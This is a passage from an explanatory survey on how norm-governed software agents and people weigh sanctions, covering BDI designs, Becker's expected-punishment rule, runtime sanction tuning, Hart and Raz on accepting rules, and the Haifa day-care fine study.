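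A norm can also lead an agent to avoid situations where the norm applies. Winikoff and colleagues give their commuter agent a separate goal for dealing with the ticket norm, with three plans: buy a ticket, knowingly travel without one, or do nothing because the norm does not apply. Before choosing how to travel, the agent adds the consequences of these plans to those of taking the train.

In their example, a ticket costs 1, driving costs 2 and the agent puts the cost of a possible fine at 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how it feels about paying for a public service. If it also cares about the environment, it behaves as follows:

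- With a factor of 0.5, the ticket feels like 0.5, which is less than the fine. The agent takes the train and buys a ticket.
- With a factor of 2, the ticket feels like 2, which is more than the fine. The agent takes the train without a ticket.
- With a factor of 1 and a car that costs less to use than either the ticket or the fine, the agent drives.

In the third case, the agent would have taken the train if it had not known about the norm, because the train would have seemed free. Checking only passengers' tickets would miss this effect, since the agent never boards.

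The design handles prohibitions on situations, such as being on a train without a valid ticket, poorly because standard BDI languages do not let an agent look ahead to see whether a plan will lead to one. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the situation, in this case boarding without a ticket. The two rules are not equivalent, because a ticket might expire during the journey. They tried the design on variations of the commuting example and left larger systems for future work.

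### Separating the norm from the sanction

In the format that López y López and colleagues use, the punishment is part of the norm. Yan and colleagues instead give norms and sanctions separate entries in the agent's program. A norm can point to one or more sanction rules, each with its own conditions.

In their example, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to complete a task. If Alice fails and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule imposes a fine. A second norm gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to collect the fine, and another rule removes Bob from the system if he does not.

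Under the emergency condition, Alice owes no fine but has still violated the norm. If the emergency were an exception to the norm, she would have violated nothing. An agent that avoids violations only because of fines would treat the two cases alike, but one that cares about complying might not. Keeping the sanction separate from the norm also lets programmers change the fine without rewriting the norm, or use the same sanction for several norms.

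This proposal deals more with responding to violations than with deciding whether to commit them. When a norm becomes active, the obligation appears among the agent's beliefs and can trigger a plan, but the programmer has to write that plan and could write different plans for different agents.

Yan and colleagues applied the design to a model of a plant that fills bottles with yogurt. A station agent runs a filling station, and a valve agent estimates how fast the liquid flows through a valve. If a bottle contains too much or too little and the valve agent has a poor record, the station agent tells it to adjust its estimate. After repeated violations, the station agent orders the valve to clean itself instead. Yan and colleagues had not yet tested this in the real plant. Compliance is also easy in this example, because the valve agent gains nothing by misfilling bottles and always carries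 out the sanctions it receives.

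## How does expected punishment enter the decision?

To work out whether a violation would leave it better off, an agent has to consider how likely punishment is. A passenger without a ticket, for example, may never meet an inspector. The agents that López y López and colleagues designed ignore the possibility of escaping punishment.

The standard way to do this comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from using their time and resources in another way. Offenders therefore need no unusual motives. They differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as:

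*p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

Here, *U* is the offender's utility function, *Y* is the offender's gain from the offence (including any enjoyment), *p* is the probability of conviction, and *f* is the punishment converted into money. The offender keeps *Y* − *f* with probability *p*, and all of *Y* otherwise.

An agent that maximises its average payoff values every unit of money equally, so *U* drops out and the formula reduces to *Y* − *pf*. If *Y* is how much more the agent gets by violating a norm than by complying, the rule is:

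*violate if the gain is greater than the probability of punishment × the size of the punishment*

The product on the right is the *expected punishment*. Suppose a taxi driver can earn an extra 10 by speeding, and the fine is 100. Speeding is then profitable on average if the chance of a fine is below 10/100, or 10%. If the chance is 5%, the expected punishment is 5 and the driver gains 5 on average. If it is 20%, the expected punishment is 20 and the driver loses 10 on average.

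The driver acts on a belief about this chance, which may be wrong. A driver who believes that it is 5% when it is really 20% will speed, expecting to gain 5 per trip, but will lose 10 per trip on average. The driver may be slow to discover the mistake, because at a true rate of 20%, about one driver in three would make five speeding trips without a fine.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the chance of punishment, can last even longer. A driver who believes the chance is 20% when it is 5% will keep to the limit and give up an average profit of 5 per trip. Since this driver never speeds, only other drivers' experience could reveal the error. A punishment also cannot deter anyone who has not heard of it, which is why Morris-Martin and colleagues say that agents must know the consequences of a violation before they decide.

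### Punishment in the cooperation game

The taxi driver's gain does not depend on what other drivers do. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's cooperation game it does, so the punishment needed to prevent defection also depends on the other player. Suppose each defector faces an expected punishment of *x*:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −3, 3 − *x* |
| **Defect** | 3 − *x*, −3 | −2 − *x*, −2 − *x* |

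Against a cooperator, defecting is better if 3 − *x* is more than 1, which means that *x* is less than 2. Against a defector, it is better if −2 − *x* is more than −3, which means that *x* is less than 1. There are three cases:

- **If *x* is below 1,** defecting is still the best response to either choice, and both players defect.
- **If *x* is between 1 and 2,** each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Defecting against a cooperator is worth the punishment, but defecting against a defector is not.
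- **If *x* is above 2,** cooperating is the best response to either choice, and both players cooperate.

In the middle case, the game has an equilibrium in which one player cooperates and the other defects. In a large population whose members meet at random, cooperating and defecting are equally good when a share *x* − 1 of the players cooperate. With an *x* of 1.5, half of them would cooperate and half would defect, although they all have the same payoffs. This may partly explain why some drivers speed and others do not, though a two-player game is a crude model of motorway driving.

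Weak punishment can be worse than none. When *x* is 0.9, both players still defect, and each gets −2.9 instead of −2. In the mixed population, the average payoff is 4*x* − 7, which is better than −2 only if *x* is above 1.25. In these figures, the punishment is a pure loss, as a prison sentence or a suspension might be. If the authority returned the fines to the players, they would lose less.

Many combinations of detection rate and fine give an *x* above 2. If the authority detects one defection in ten, the fine must exceed 20. If it detects half of them, a fine just over 4 is enough. Under the simple rule, it makes no difference to the players which combination the authority chooses.

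### Does certainty deter more than severity?

People with experience of the courts have long thought that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. Becker quotes Lord Shawness, who said in 1965 that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment", and also cites the eighteenth-century economist and criminologist Cesare Beccaria.

Becker cites statistical studies by Smigel and Ehrlich from the 1960s that support this view. They compared seven serious crimes across American states, including murder, robbery, burglary and car theft. States where conviction was more likely or punishment was heavier had fewer offences, and the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. A 10% increase in either the probability of conviction or the severity of punishment generally went with a drop in offences of less than 10%.

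This evidence is old, and comparisons between states cannot show what caused the difference. The probability of conviction is convictions divided by offences, so if one state's police record more offences, its crime rate goes up and its apparent probability of conviction goes down, even if nobody behaves differently. Prison also reduces crime without deterring anyone, because prisoners cannot commit most offences while they are inside.

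If certainty does deter more, the simple rule must be wrong about at least some offenders. Becker explains this by their attitude to risk. A 20% chance of a fine of 100 and a 10% chance of a fine of 200 both have an expected punishment of 20. But the larger fine might hurt somebody with little money three times as much as the smaller one. If the fine of 100 counts as 100 for them, the fine of 200 counts as 300. A 10% chance of the larger fine then counts as 30, while a 20% chance of the smaller one still counts as 20. This person is averse to risk, and the more severe punishment deters them more.

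For somebody else, the larger fine might hurt only one and a half times as much. A 10% chance of it then counts as 15, so the more certain punishment deters more. Becker shows that, in general, a given percentage increase in probability deters more than the same percentage increase in punishment if the offender prefers risk, and less if the offender is averse to it. He concludes that offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

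But delay could produce the same pattern. Suppose an offender cares 20% less about each year in prison than about the year before it. A five-year sentence then counts as about 3.4 years and a ten-year sentence as about 4.5. Doubling the sentence increases the expected punishment by only a third, whereas doubling the probability of conviction doubles it. Becker's *f* allows for this, because he defines the cost of imprisonment as a discounted sum. But a study that measured severity by sentence length would find that certainty mattered more even if every offender were neutral to risk.

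Delay affects a single fine differently. If the taxi driver has a 12% chance of a fine of 100, the expected punishment is 12 and the driver does better not to speed. If the fine arrives months later and the driver discounts it by a quarter, the expected punishment falls to 9 and the driver speeds. Discounting weakens the deterrent effects of certainty and severity equally, so impatience alone cannot explain why one should deter more than the other.

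Mistaken beliefs are a third possible explanation. Drivers who are sure they will get away with speeding expect no fine, so a larger one does not affect them. More patrols might, if the drivers notice them, but a secret increase in detection would deter nobody until people heard about the extra fines. Actual conviction rates do not measure what offenders believed, so comparing them cannot separate this explanation from the other two.

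All three explanations still assume that people weigh gains against punishments, and they leave out the possibility that a fine changes how people see the rule, which can even increase violations.

### Planning with penalties

Real decisions often involve a series of actions, several goals and more than one norm. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner for such cases. It generates every plan up to a chosen length that achieves at least one goal, including plans that violate norms. Each plan's score is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total penalty for the norms it violates, and the planner picks the plan with the highest score.

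In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and setting up a camp for survivors is worth 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within three time steps of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5. Another requires the agent to stop distributing water within two steps of detecting poison in it, with a penalty of 10. The planner finds these plans:

| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Score |
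|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Hospital | None | 25 |
| **2** | Hospital and camp | Two of the shelter norm | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| **3** | Hospital and camp | None | 25 + 18 = 43 |

The agent chooses the third plan. If that plan were unavailable, it would choose the second and deliberately violate the shelter norm, because the camp is worth more than the two penalties. It would accept three violations for the camp but not four, whose penalties would total 20.

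The penalties can discourage the agent from checking for danger, which is unlikely to be what the writer of a safety rule would want. In the second plan, the agent checks for shocks twice shortly before it builds, and each check starts a new ban on building. In the third, it does not check again, so no new ban begins and it scores better. A norm that applied whenever a shock occurred, whether or not the agent had checked for it, would remove this incentive.

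Shams and colleagues subtract the full penalty for every violation, as if detection were certain. A designer could instead multiply each penalty by the probability of detection. If that probability were 20% for each violation in the second plan, the plan's score would rise from 33 to 41. Their program is a proof of concept and does not yet make a new plan when something interrupts the old one.

Subtracting a penalty also leaves out how the punishment affects the agent's future. A suspended driver cannot earn, and an agent sent back to its starting point must repeat the journey. A *Markov decision process* can represent such effects. It describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and the rewards along the way. Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*,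 include the reactions to violations in such a process, so that the agent can work out how a violation would affect its expected utility and its future options.

The rule for the taxi driver then becomes:

*violate if the gain is greater than the probability of punishment × (the fine + the loss of future earnings)*

Suppose a taxi driver would gain 10 by speeding and has a 5% chance of being punished. If the only punishment is a fine of 100, the expected punishment is 5, and the driver speeds. If the police also take the taxi off the road for a week, which costs 300 in lost fares, the expected punishment is 5% of 400, or 20, and the driver keeps to the limit. But a driver who plans to retire tomorrow has no fares to lose and will still speed. So two drivers with the same gain, the same fine and the same chance of punishment can make different decisions.

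An agent can also do this calculation before a norm applies to it. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues use the method to evaluate electronic contracts. Before signing, an agent estimates how much it can expect to gain and how likely it is to violate the terms. It could then refuse a contract whose penalties it cannot reliably avoid, even if it intends to comply.

### How much enforcement is worth paying for?

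So far the punishment has been a given, but somebody has to choose it and pay for it. Becker looks for the policy that minimises the total loss to society, which has three parts:

*total loss = net harm from offences + cost of catching and convicting offenders + cost of punishing them*

A fine costs society almost nothing apart from the expense of collecting it, because somebody else receives what the offender pays. Imprisonment hurts the prisoner and also requires guards, buildings and food. Because every conviction uses resources, preventing another offence eventually costs more than the offence itself. The best policy therefore usually leaves some offences unprevented.

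A 10% chance of a fine of 100 and a 0.1% chance of a fine of 10,000 both give an expected punishment of 10, but the second requires far less policing. The simple rule therefore implies, awkwardly, that if offenders are neutral to risk, the authority should keep reducing the probability of punishment and increasing the fine. If they are averse to risk, the case is even stronger. Becker suggests that the saving on policing may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to punish severely but convict rarely.

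In Becker's theory, a high probability of conviction is worth its cost only if offenders prefer risk. Rare, enormous fines have other drawbacks. An agent that owns 500 cannot pay 10,000, so a 0.1% chance of the fine amounts to an expected punishment of at most 0.5. A software agent with no money and no future in the system may have nothing to lose. Agents may also ignore a chance that small. A mistaken conviction would ruin an agent that had complied.

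In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (2014), Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi simulated norm enforcement from the authority's side. Ten agents at a time travelled through lanes of cells between randomly chosen entrances and exits. They could not see one another, so norms set the direction of travel in each of the eight lanes. An agent that the monitors caught going the wrong way paid a fine and had to turn round. The agents were selfish and knew the probability of detection, but not whether the monitors would detect a particular violation.

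Fagundes and colleagues simulated an authority whose only income was fines. It paid for each sanction and for monitoring, which became more expensive at an increasing rate as the probability of detection rose. They tried detection probabilities from 1% to 13%, running each simulation for a million steps. The authority made a profit up to about 9%, with the highest profit at 3%.

However, Fagundes and colleagues warn that at 3% the agents may violate the norms too often for the norms to coordinate traffic. An authority funded by fines would also have monitoring costs but no income if it deterred everybody. They therefore suggest looking for a level of detection at which fines can cover the cost of enforcement while coordination problems stay below an acceptable maximum. Their exact figures depend on their cost formula, and the paper gives the fine as 0.1 in one place and 1.0 in another, so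 the general pattern is more informative than the 3%.

These calculations assume a central authority. If the agents punish one another, each of them has to decide whether punishing is worth the cost.

### Changing the sanctions while the system runs

A designer may not know in advance how large a sanction needs to be. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes a supervisor program that adjusts the sanction while the system is running. The program needs an estimate of what the agents want and how much they would pay for it. It also learns from experience whether the system works better when agents obey the norm.

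They tested this on a simulated ring road with two lanes. The city council wants cars to get round quickly and wants few of them to come to a halt. It sets a speed limit and a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3 units. Three of the four types of driver prefer to go fast. "Brave rich" drivers will pay up to 2 for it, "brave middle-class" drivers up to 1, and "brave poor" drivers nothing. "Cautious" drivers prefer to go slowly anyway. The supervisor can work out from this what share of drivers have a reason to speed at each level of fine:

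| Fine | Equal numbers of each type | 75% cautious | 75% brave rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 75% | 25% | 92% |
| **1** | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| **2** | 25% | 8% | 75% |
| **3** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are upper limits, because a driver who wants to speed may be stuck in traffic. The monitors in the simulation detect every violation, so the expected punishment equals the fine.

The supervisor records how often the council's objectives are met when drivers obey and when they do not. It keeps separate records for light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle on the road. It stores the results as probabilities in a *Bayesian network*, a model of how the chances of different events depend on one another.

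Dell'Anna and colleagues propose two ways to use the records. The simpler one, *synergy*, determines only the direction of change. If obeying the speed limit helps, the supervisor tries the nearest untested fine that should reduce speeding. If obeying makes things worse, it tries one that should increase speeding.

The other method, *sensitivity*, also estimates how large the change should be. Suppose the council meets its objectives 90% of the time when drivers obey and 50% of the time when they speed. If half of them speed, it succeeds 70% of the time. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs to reduce the share of speeders to 25%, since 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. Based on the table, a fine of 2 should achieve this when there are equal numbers of each type of driver.

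Four possible fines in each of four traffic conditions give 256 combinations. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested two speed limits on three populations of drivers, starting from every combination. On average, sensitivity took 4.98 steps to find a combination that met the target, and synergy took 14.73. Three search methods that did not use the records took 92.39 on average.

The last figure overstates the improvement. One of the three methods was especially poor and took 209 steps. The best took 31, which is still slower than trying the combinations in random order. In the five tests for which the paper gives the number of successful combinations, a random search would need about 9 changes on average, compared with about 5 steps for sensitivity, so the records help by a factor of roughly two rather than twenty.

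Their advantage is clearer in difficult cases. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020), a follow-up, added a norm on the minimum distance between cars and compared six methods in 12 experiments. In the hardest experiment, only 3 of 256 combinations met the target. The best method needed about 12 steps on average, exploring about 5% of the combinations, and the others needed between 21 and 52 steps. A random search would find one of the three after trying about 25% of the combinations on average, although the paper states that it would have to explore 98.8%.

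That method calculates the changes to both norms together. A similar method calculated the change to each norm's fine as if the other fine would stay the same, and then changed both. It did worst on average. In the easiest experiments, where more than a quarter of the combinations worked, the choice of method hardly mattered.

The follow-up assumes that the supervisor estimates the drivers' preferences accurately and that these preferences do not change. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that agents could declare their preferences before they enter a system, or that the supervisor could learn them from behaviour. Declarations may be unreliable, because a driver who would pay 2 to speed has a reason to claim they would pay nothing, so that the supervisor thinks a fine of 1 would stop everyone. Learning from behaviour partly avoids this problem, though a patient driver could avoid speeding for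 a while to keep the fine low.

The supervisor does not always try to prevent violations. In one of the 2019 tests, three-quarters of the drivers were cautious and the speed limit was only 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h. The council met its target only when some drivers broke the limit. With an obstacle and light traffic, for example, the share of drivers breaking it had to be between 9% and 17%. A fine of 3 would have made everyone comply, so the council would have missed its target. The best fine was one that a few drivers were willing to pay.

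## Is an agent that obeys only to avoid punishment following a norm?

A fine that some drivers are willing to pay, like the one on the ring road, works like a price. If every sanction works this way, "you must not speed" means only that speeding costs a certain amount. Some lawyers and many economists have found it useful to think of law this way, but several philosophers of law argue that this view leaves out what distinguishes a rule from a threat.

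### The norm as a price

Oliver Wendell Holmes (1897), in *The Path of the Law*, advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about material consequences. For the bad man, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does or fails to do certain things. He sees no difference between a fine of 100 for doing something and a tax of 100 on doing it. If he is a builder who has promised to finish a house by June, he sees the promise as a choice between finishing on time and paying damages.

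Holmes, an American judge, used the bad man to stop lawyers from confusing legal duties with moral ones. He was not recommending that people live like him, and he described the law as a deposit of society's moral life. Economists later used much the same figure to predict behaviour. Becker's rule, which compares the gain from an offence with its expected punishment, fits the bad man exactly. In *Expressive Law and Economics*, Cooter writes that economic analysis has had great success by treating a legal sanction as if it were a market price.

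This approach is useful because it makes definite predictions from things we can measure or estimate, such as the size of a fine and the chance of getting caught. It explains why the same driver speeds on an empty road and slows down near a camera, without assuming any respect for the law. It can even make some violations look desirable. If detection is certain and the fine equals the harm speeding does to others, selfish drivers will speed only when they gain more than others lose.

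Holmes's bad man still counts as a normative agent, much like the ones that López y López calls pressured.

### Accepting a rule

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the bad man's attitude is only one of those people take towards the law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he contrasted it with the *internal point of view*, the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a standard of conduct. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, describes this attitude as a commitment to conform to the rule, criticise others who do not, regard such criticism as legitimate, and express it with words such as "ought" and "wrong".

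Two passengers may both always buy a ticket, one because of the inspectors and the other because passengers are supposed to. While the inspectors are working, nobody can tell the two apart from ticket sales. If the inspectors go on strike, the first stops paying and sees nothing wrong with others doing the same, while the second keeps paying and thinks the first is in the wrong.

However, people can accept a rule without morally approving of it. Hart allowed that they might do so out of tradition, a wish to do as others do, or long-term self-interest. As Shapiro points out, a judge might apply the law just to collect a salary. Fear of punishment could therefore be someone's reason for accepting a rule. Suppose a taxi driver fears losing her licence, so she resolves to keep to the speed limit everywhere, stops looking out for patrols, and reproaches colleagues who speed. She seems to be following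 the norm, although fear led her to it. A driver who watches for police and slows down only when he sees them complies with the norm but does not follow it in Hart's sense.

Hart also argued that a legal system could not consist entirely of bad men, because at least its officials have to accept the rules that determine what counts as law. Holmes's definition is little help to a judge, who can hardly discover what the law requires by predicting her own decision. It also leaves out people who are willing to do their duty and only want to know what it is. Hart's argument does not show how many ordinary citizens are like this, and most of them could be bad men as long as the officials were not.

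### Setting reasons aside

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, argues in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999) that a person who accepts a rule treats it as both a reason to perform the required act and an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on some of the competing reasons. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, and it excludes some reasons for staying away, such as a more entertaining invitation.

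An exclusionary reason differs from a very strong ordinary reason because it excludes only some kinds of consideration. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, notes that the promise to go to lunch may still give way if an elderly relative urgently needs help. If an agent instead gave the promise a large weight, that weight might have to be 50 to outweigh every tempting invitation, but then the agent would also go to lunch when the relative's need counted for 40.

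This account suggests what is wrong with reconsidering a rule in every case. A warehouse robot, for example, might have a rule against entering aisles marked as closed. Of every 100 such aisles it comes to, 95 are blocked, and entering one wastes 10 seconds. The other five have been cleared but are still marked, and using one saves 10 seconds. The robot's sensors are right 80% of the time about whether an aisle is blocked.

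If the robot trusts its sensors, it enters four of the five clear aisles and saves 40 seconds, but it also enters 19 of the 95 blocked ones and loses 190 seconds. That leaves it 150 seconds worse off than if it had obeyed. It would have to be right more than 95% of the time to do better than the rule. Whoever closed the aisles knew something the robot did not. When the robot decides for itself, it ignores that knowledge, and other robots cannot rely on it to stay out.

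But a better calculation would solve the robot's problem. When its sensors indicate that a closed aisle is clear, they are right only 4 times out of 23. A robot that knew this would stay out after weighing all its reasons, without excluding any. In *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, Himma (2024) argues more generally that deliberation never requires exclusionary reasons if people reason as they objectively should.

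Himma's conclusion is plausible for an agent that knows how reliable its judgement is. People often do not know this, and a driver who is late for work may be especially bad at judging whether speeding is safe. Such agents could do better by refusing to reconsider the question than by trying to answer it correctly each time. Raz's idea may therefore be more useful as advice to fallible agents than as a description of perfect reasoning.

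### The economist's reply

Economists can also accommodate Hart's point by adding a preference. Cooter, in *The Intrinsic Value of Obeying a Law*, interprets the internal point of view in terms of preferences to perform legal obligations, which belong with what a person wants rather than with the constraints on what they can have. The rule for deliberate violation then becomes:

*violate if the gain is greater than the expected punishment + the agent's own cost of disobeying*

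A taxi driver who gains 10 by speeding and faces an expected punishment of 5 will speed if he is the bad man, who loses nothing from disobeying itself. A driver who loses 6 from disobeying itself keeps to the limit, since 5 + 6 is more than 10, but would speed if there were no police. A driver who loses 12 would keep to the limit even then. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* similarly distinguishes "externalizers", who care about the law only because of sanctions, from "internalizers", who are motivated to conform whatever the consequences of defiance.

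This reply could explain why so many drivers keep to the limit where there are no cameras. It can also imitate exclusion if the utility function gives no weight to tempting invitations whenever the agent has made a promise. However, economists who accept it can no longer say that the penalty alone predicts behaviour. They also need evidence of an agent's disutility from disobeying that is separate from the behaviour they want to explain, because otherwise they could explain any act of obedience by assuming a high enough disutility.

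A punishment may also change the other term in the extended rule, people's reluctance to disobey. If a fine reduces this reluctance by more than it adds to the expected punishment, it will increase violations.

### The day-care fines

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) report what appears to be an example in *A Fine is a Price*. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents were late. The contract specified no consequence for lateness.

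For four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The fine was added to a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels and went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed behind. After 12 weeks, the managers cancelled the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre per week.

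| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The small rise in the last four weeks was not statistically significant. Each centre had about 34 children, with five pickups a week per child, so the share of late pickups rose from roughly 5% to 11%, and parents were still on time for nearly nine in ten pickups.

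A fixed price cannot explain this pattern, because lateness was free in both the first and last periods but more than twice as common in the last. Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations, one of which assumes that parents are entirely selfish. Before the fine, parents did not know how a manager would react to frequent lateness, and may have worried that she would expel their child. When she responded with a 10-shekel fine, they could infer that she was probably not so severe.

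Another explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Before the fine, parents may have thought that the teacher who waited was doing them a favour they should not exploit. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, similarly suggests that most parents had been punctual because they thought it was right. With a fine in place, they could regard the extra time as a service and buy as much as they liked. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

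The two explanations are hard to separate because they work the same way in the extended rule. Suppose a parent gains 11 from coming late, but something worth 12 holds them back, either fear of expulsion or reluctance to exploit the teacher. If the fine removes that restraint, coming late costs only the fine of 10, so the parent starts coming late. A parent who gains only 8 stays punctual until the fine ends and then comes late too.

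One could test the explanations by telling parents from the beginning that they would never face anything worse than a fine. Introducing the fine should then reduce lateness if parents had only feared expulsion, but might still increase lateness if they had been considerate.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that lateness may sustain itself, because once several parents are late, one more adds almost nothing to the time a teacher has to stay. The fine may have moved the centres from a pattern in which few parents were late to one in which many were.

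### How reliable is the result?

A 2005 post on Econlib quotes the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who found it hard to believe that the experiment had gone as described. He looked into the procedure and complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, Nick Brown adds that the number of children at each centre seems never to change over the 20 weeks. A reader replies that the paper gives only one figure per centre, which may just be the number enrolled.

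Gneezy and Rustichini repeated their study, partly in response to Rubinstein. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), an unpublished draft, describes ten centres that they observed for 18 weeks. This time they recorded each family's lateness, and the managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Lateness rose again at the six centres with a fine of 10 shekels, and rose further, by a statistically significant amount, after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

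Readers of the blog post also discuss a later study by other researchers, who asked people online to imagine being the parents. Respondents said that a fine would make them come late less often, and that they would return to their old behaviour when it ended. Stated intentions are weak evidence of what parents actually do, and people who answer surveys for pay may be unusually sensitive to money. Because this study was a survey, the only field evidence discussed here comes from the two researchers who first reported the effect.

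The studies make it plausible that a small fine can backfire, but they are too narrow to show how often this happens. Gneezy and Rustichini expect a large enough fine to reduce lateness. Their result gives no reason to think that motorists treat an established speeding fine as permission to speed, because the day-care fine was new and small, it replaced an unspecified consequence, and late parents could be sure they would have to pay it.

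### Punishment with a message

The notice announcing the day-care fine reminded parents of the closing time and stated the amount, but did not mention the teachers who had to stay late. In *The Normative Power of Sanction. A Simulation Model*, Andrighetto and Villatoro ask whether punishment works better if the punisher also makes clear that the violator has broken a norm.

In one simulation, 100 agents met in pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. A cooperator could then punish a defecting partner by taking away either 3 or 5 points. Bare punishment imposed only this loss, while the other kind also told the defector that cooperation was the norm.

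Each agent adjusted its probability of cooperating after each round. Self-interest made it less likely to cooperate if defecting had just increased its payoff. The norm also influenced this probability, but only once the agent had recognised it. To recognise the norm, the agent had to hear at least two messages about it from agents who had themselves cooperated, and observe ten acts that complied with the norm or defended it.

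From then on, the agent kept a score for the norm's *salience*, or how important the norm seemed in the group. The score rose when the agent complied or saw others comply, and fell when it saw a defector go unpunished. The higher the score, the more the norm pushed the agent to cooperate.

When the loss was 3 points, bare punishment failed to produce cooperation. Agents began with a 50% chance of punishing, so defecting against a cooperator initially earned 3.5 on average, more than the 3 for cooperating. Punishment with a message worked at this level only if at least 70 of the 100 agents held the norm from the start. A loss of 5 points affected defectors much more strongly, and punishment with a message then required about 17% fewer punishments than bare punishment, at a total cost about 17% lower. The 20.93% saving reported in the paper is actually how much more bare punishment cost than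 punishment with a message.

Andrighetto and Villatoro also switched off all punishment after 600 steps. Agents that had received messages kept cooperating longer, which would give a designer more time to repair a failed enforcement system.

These results follow partly from how the researchers built the agents. The salience score gives a punishment with a message a weight of 0.99 and a bare punishment 0.33, so the message was bound to strengthen the norm more. The simulation mainly shows what happens if people react this way, and some evidence suggests that they do. Andrighetto and Villatoro cite experiments by Noussair and Tucker in which purely symbolic punishment, with no material penalty, increased cooperation. Villatoro Segura compared a related design with human subjects in similar games and reports that the agents behaved like the people.

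### Internalisation

Agents with a salience score still weigh the norm against their own rewards. With *internalisation*, the agent instead comes to follow the norm for its own sake, regardless of sanctions. Villatoro Segura models this with a separate module that links compliance to the agent's own goals. Internalisation saves computation because the agent no longer has to calculate the expected punishment for breaking the norm. In his simulations, agents that had internalised norms performed efficiently and could still adapt to changes.

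The greatest advantage of agents that have internalised a norm is that they comply when nobody is watching. Suppose 100 drivers face the taxi driver's choice, with a gain of 10, a fine of 100 and a detection rate of 5%. If all of them are selfish, they will all speed, but if 80 have internalised the limit, only the other 20 will. Deterring those 20 still requires a detection rate above 10%, so internalisation lets a society spend less on enforcement mainly because a low rate is tolerable when fewer drivers speed.

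In *Do Good Laws Make Good Citizens?*, Cooter argues that law can influence behaviour by expressing values, deterring violations and getting citizens to internalise values, and that the third is the hardest for the state to achieve. A software designer may have an easier task, since they can write a norm into an agent's goals.

But a norm that was useful when agents internalised it can later become harmful. For example, when the ring road's speed limit was too low, the council needed some drivers to break it. Drivers who obeyed only to avoid the fine would have responded at once if the council had lowered it, but this would not have worked if every driver had internalised the limit.

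Andrighetto and Villatoro's agents can abandon a norm that is losing support, because unpunished violations reduce its salience. However, salience depends only on compliance, punishment and messages, not on whether the norm does any good. If a norm began to harm outsiders while everyone kept obeying and defending it, its salience would stay high. An agent's own compliance also raises salience, so obedience tends to reinforce itself. Hart observed that people can accept a rule they realise is morally objectionable, so they might keep following a norm even if they knew it was harmful.

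The danger depends on how much the agent has stopped considering. Villatoro Segura's design includes a module for urgent situations, and he tested whether agents could violate norms selectively in emergencies. Raz's account also allows exceptions, since a rule excludes only some competing reasons. A driver who has ruled out speeding for convenience can still speed to get an injured passenger to hospital, but one who obeys the limit without considering any reasons would not.

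## When is it right to break a norm on purpose?

Suppose two drivers break the speed limit on purpose. One wants to get home early and has decided the fine is worth paying. The other is taking an injured passenger to hospital. Most people would forgive the second driver, because they would want a driver to do the same for them.

### Reasons that other people could accept

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies to artificial agents the philosopher Bernard Gert's test for whether breaking a norm is justifiable. A violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial people would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would.

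People seem to judge everyday rules in a similar way. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 301 people about 25 situations where someone wants to skip a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. For instance, it seems more acceptable for a customer to skip the queue for a glass of tap water than for another soda, although the water might take just as long to serve.

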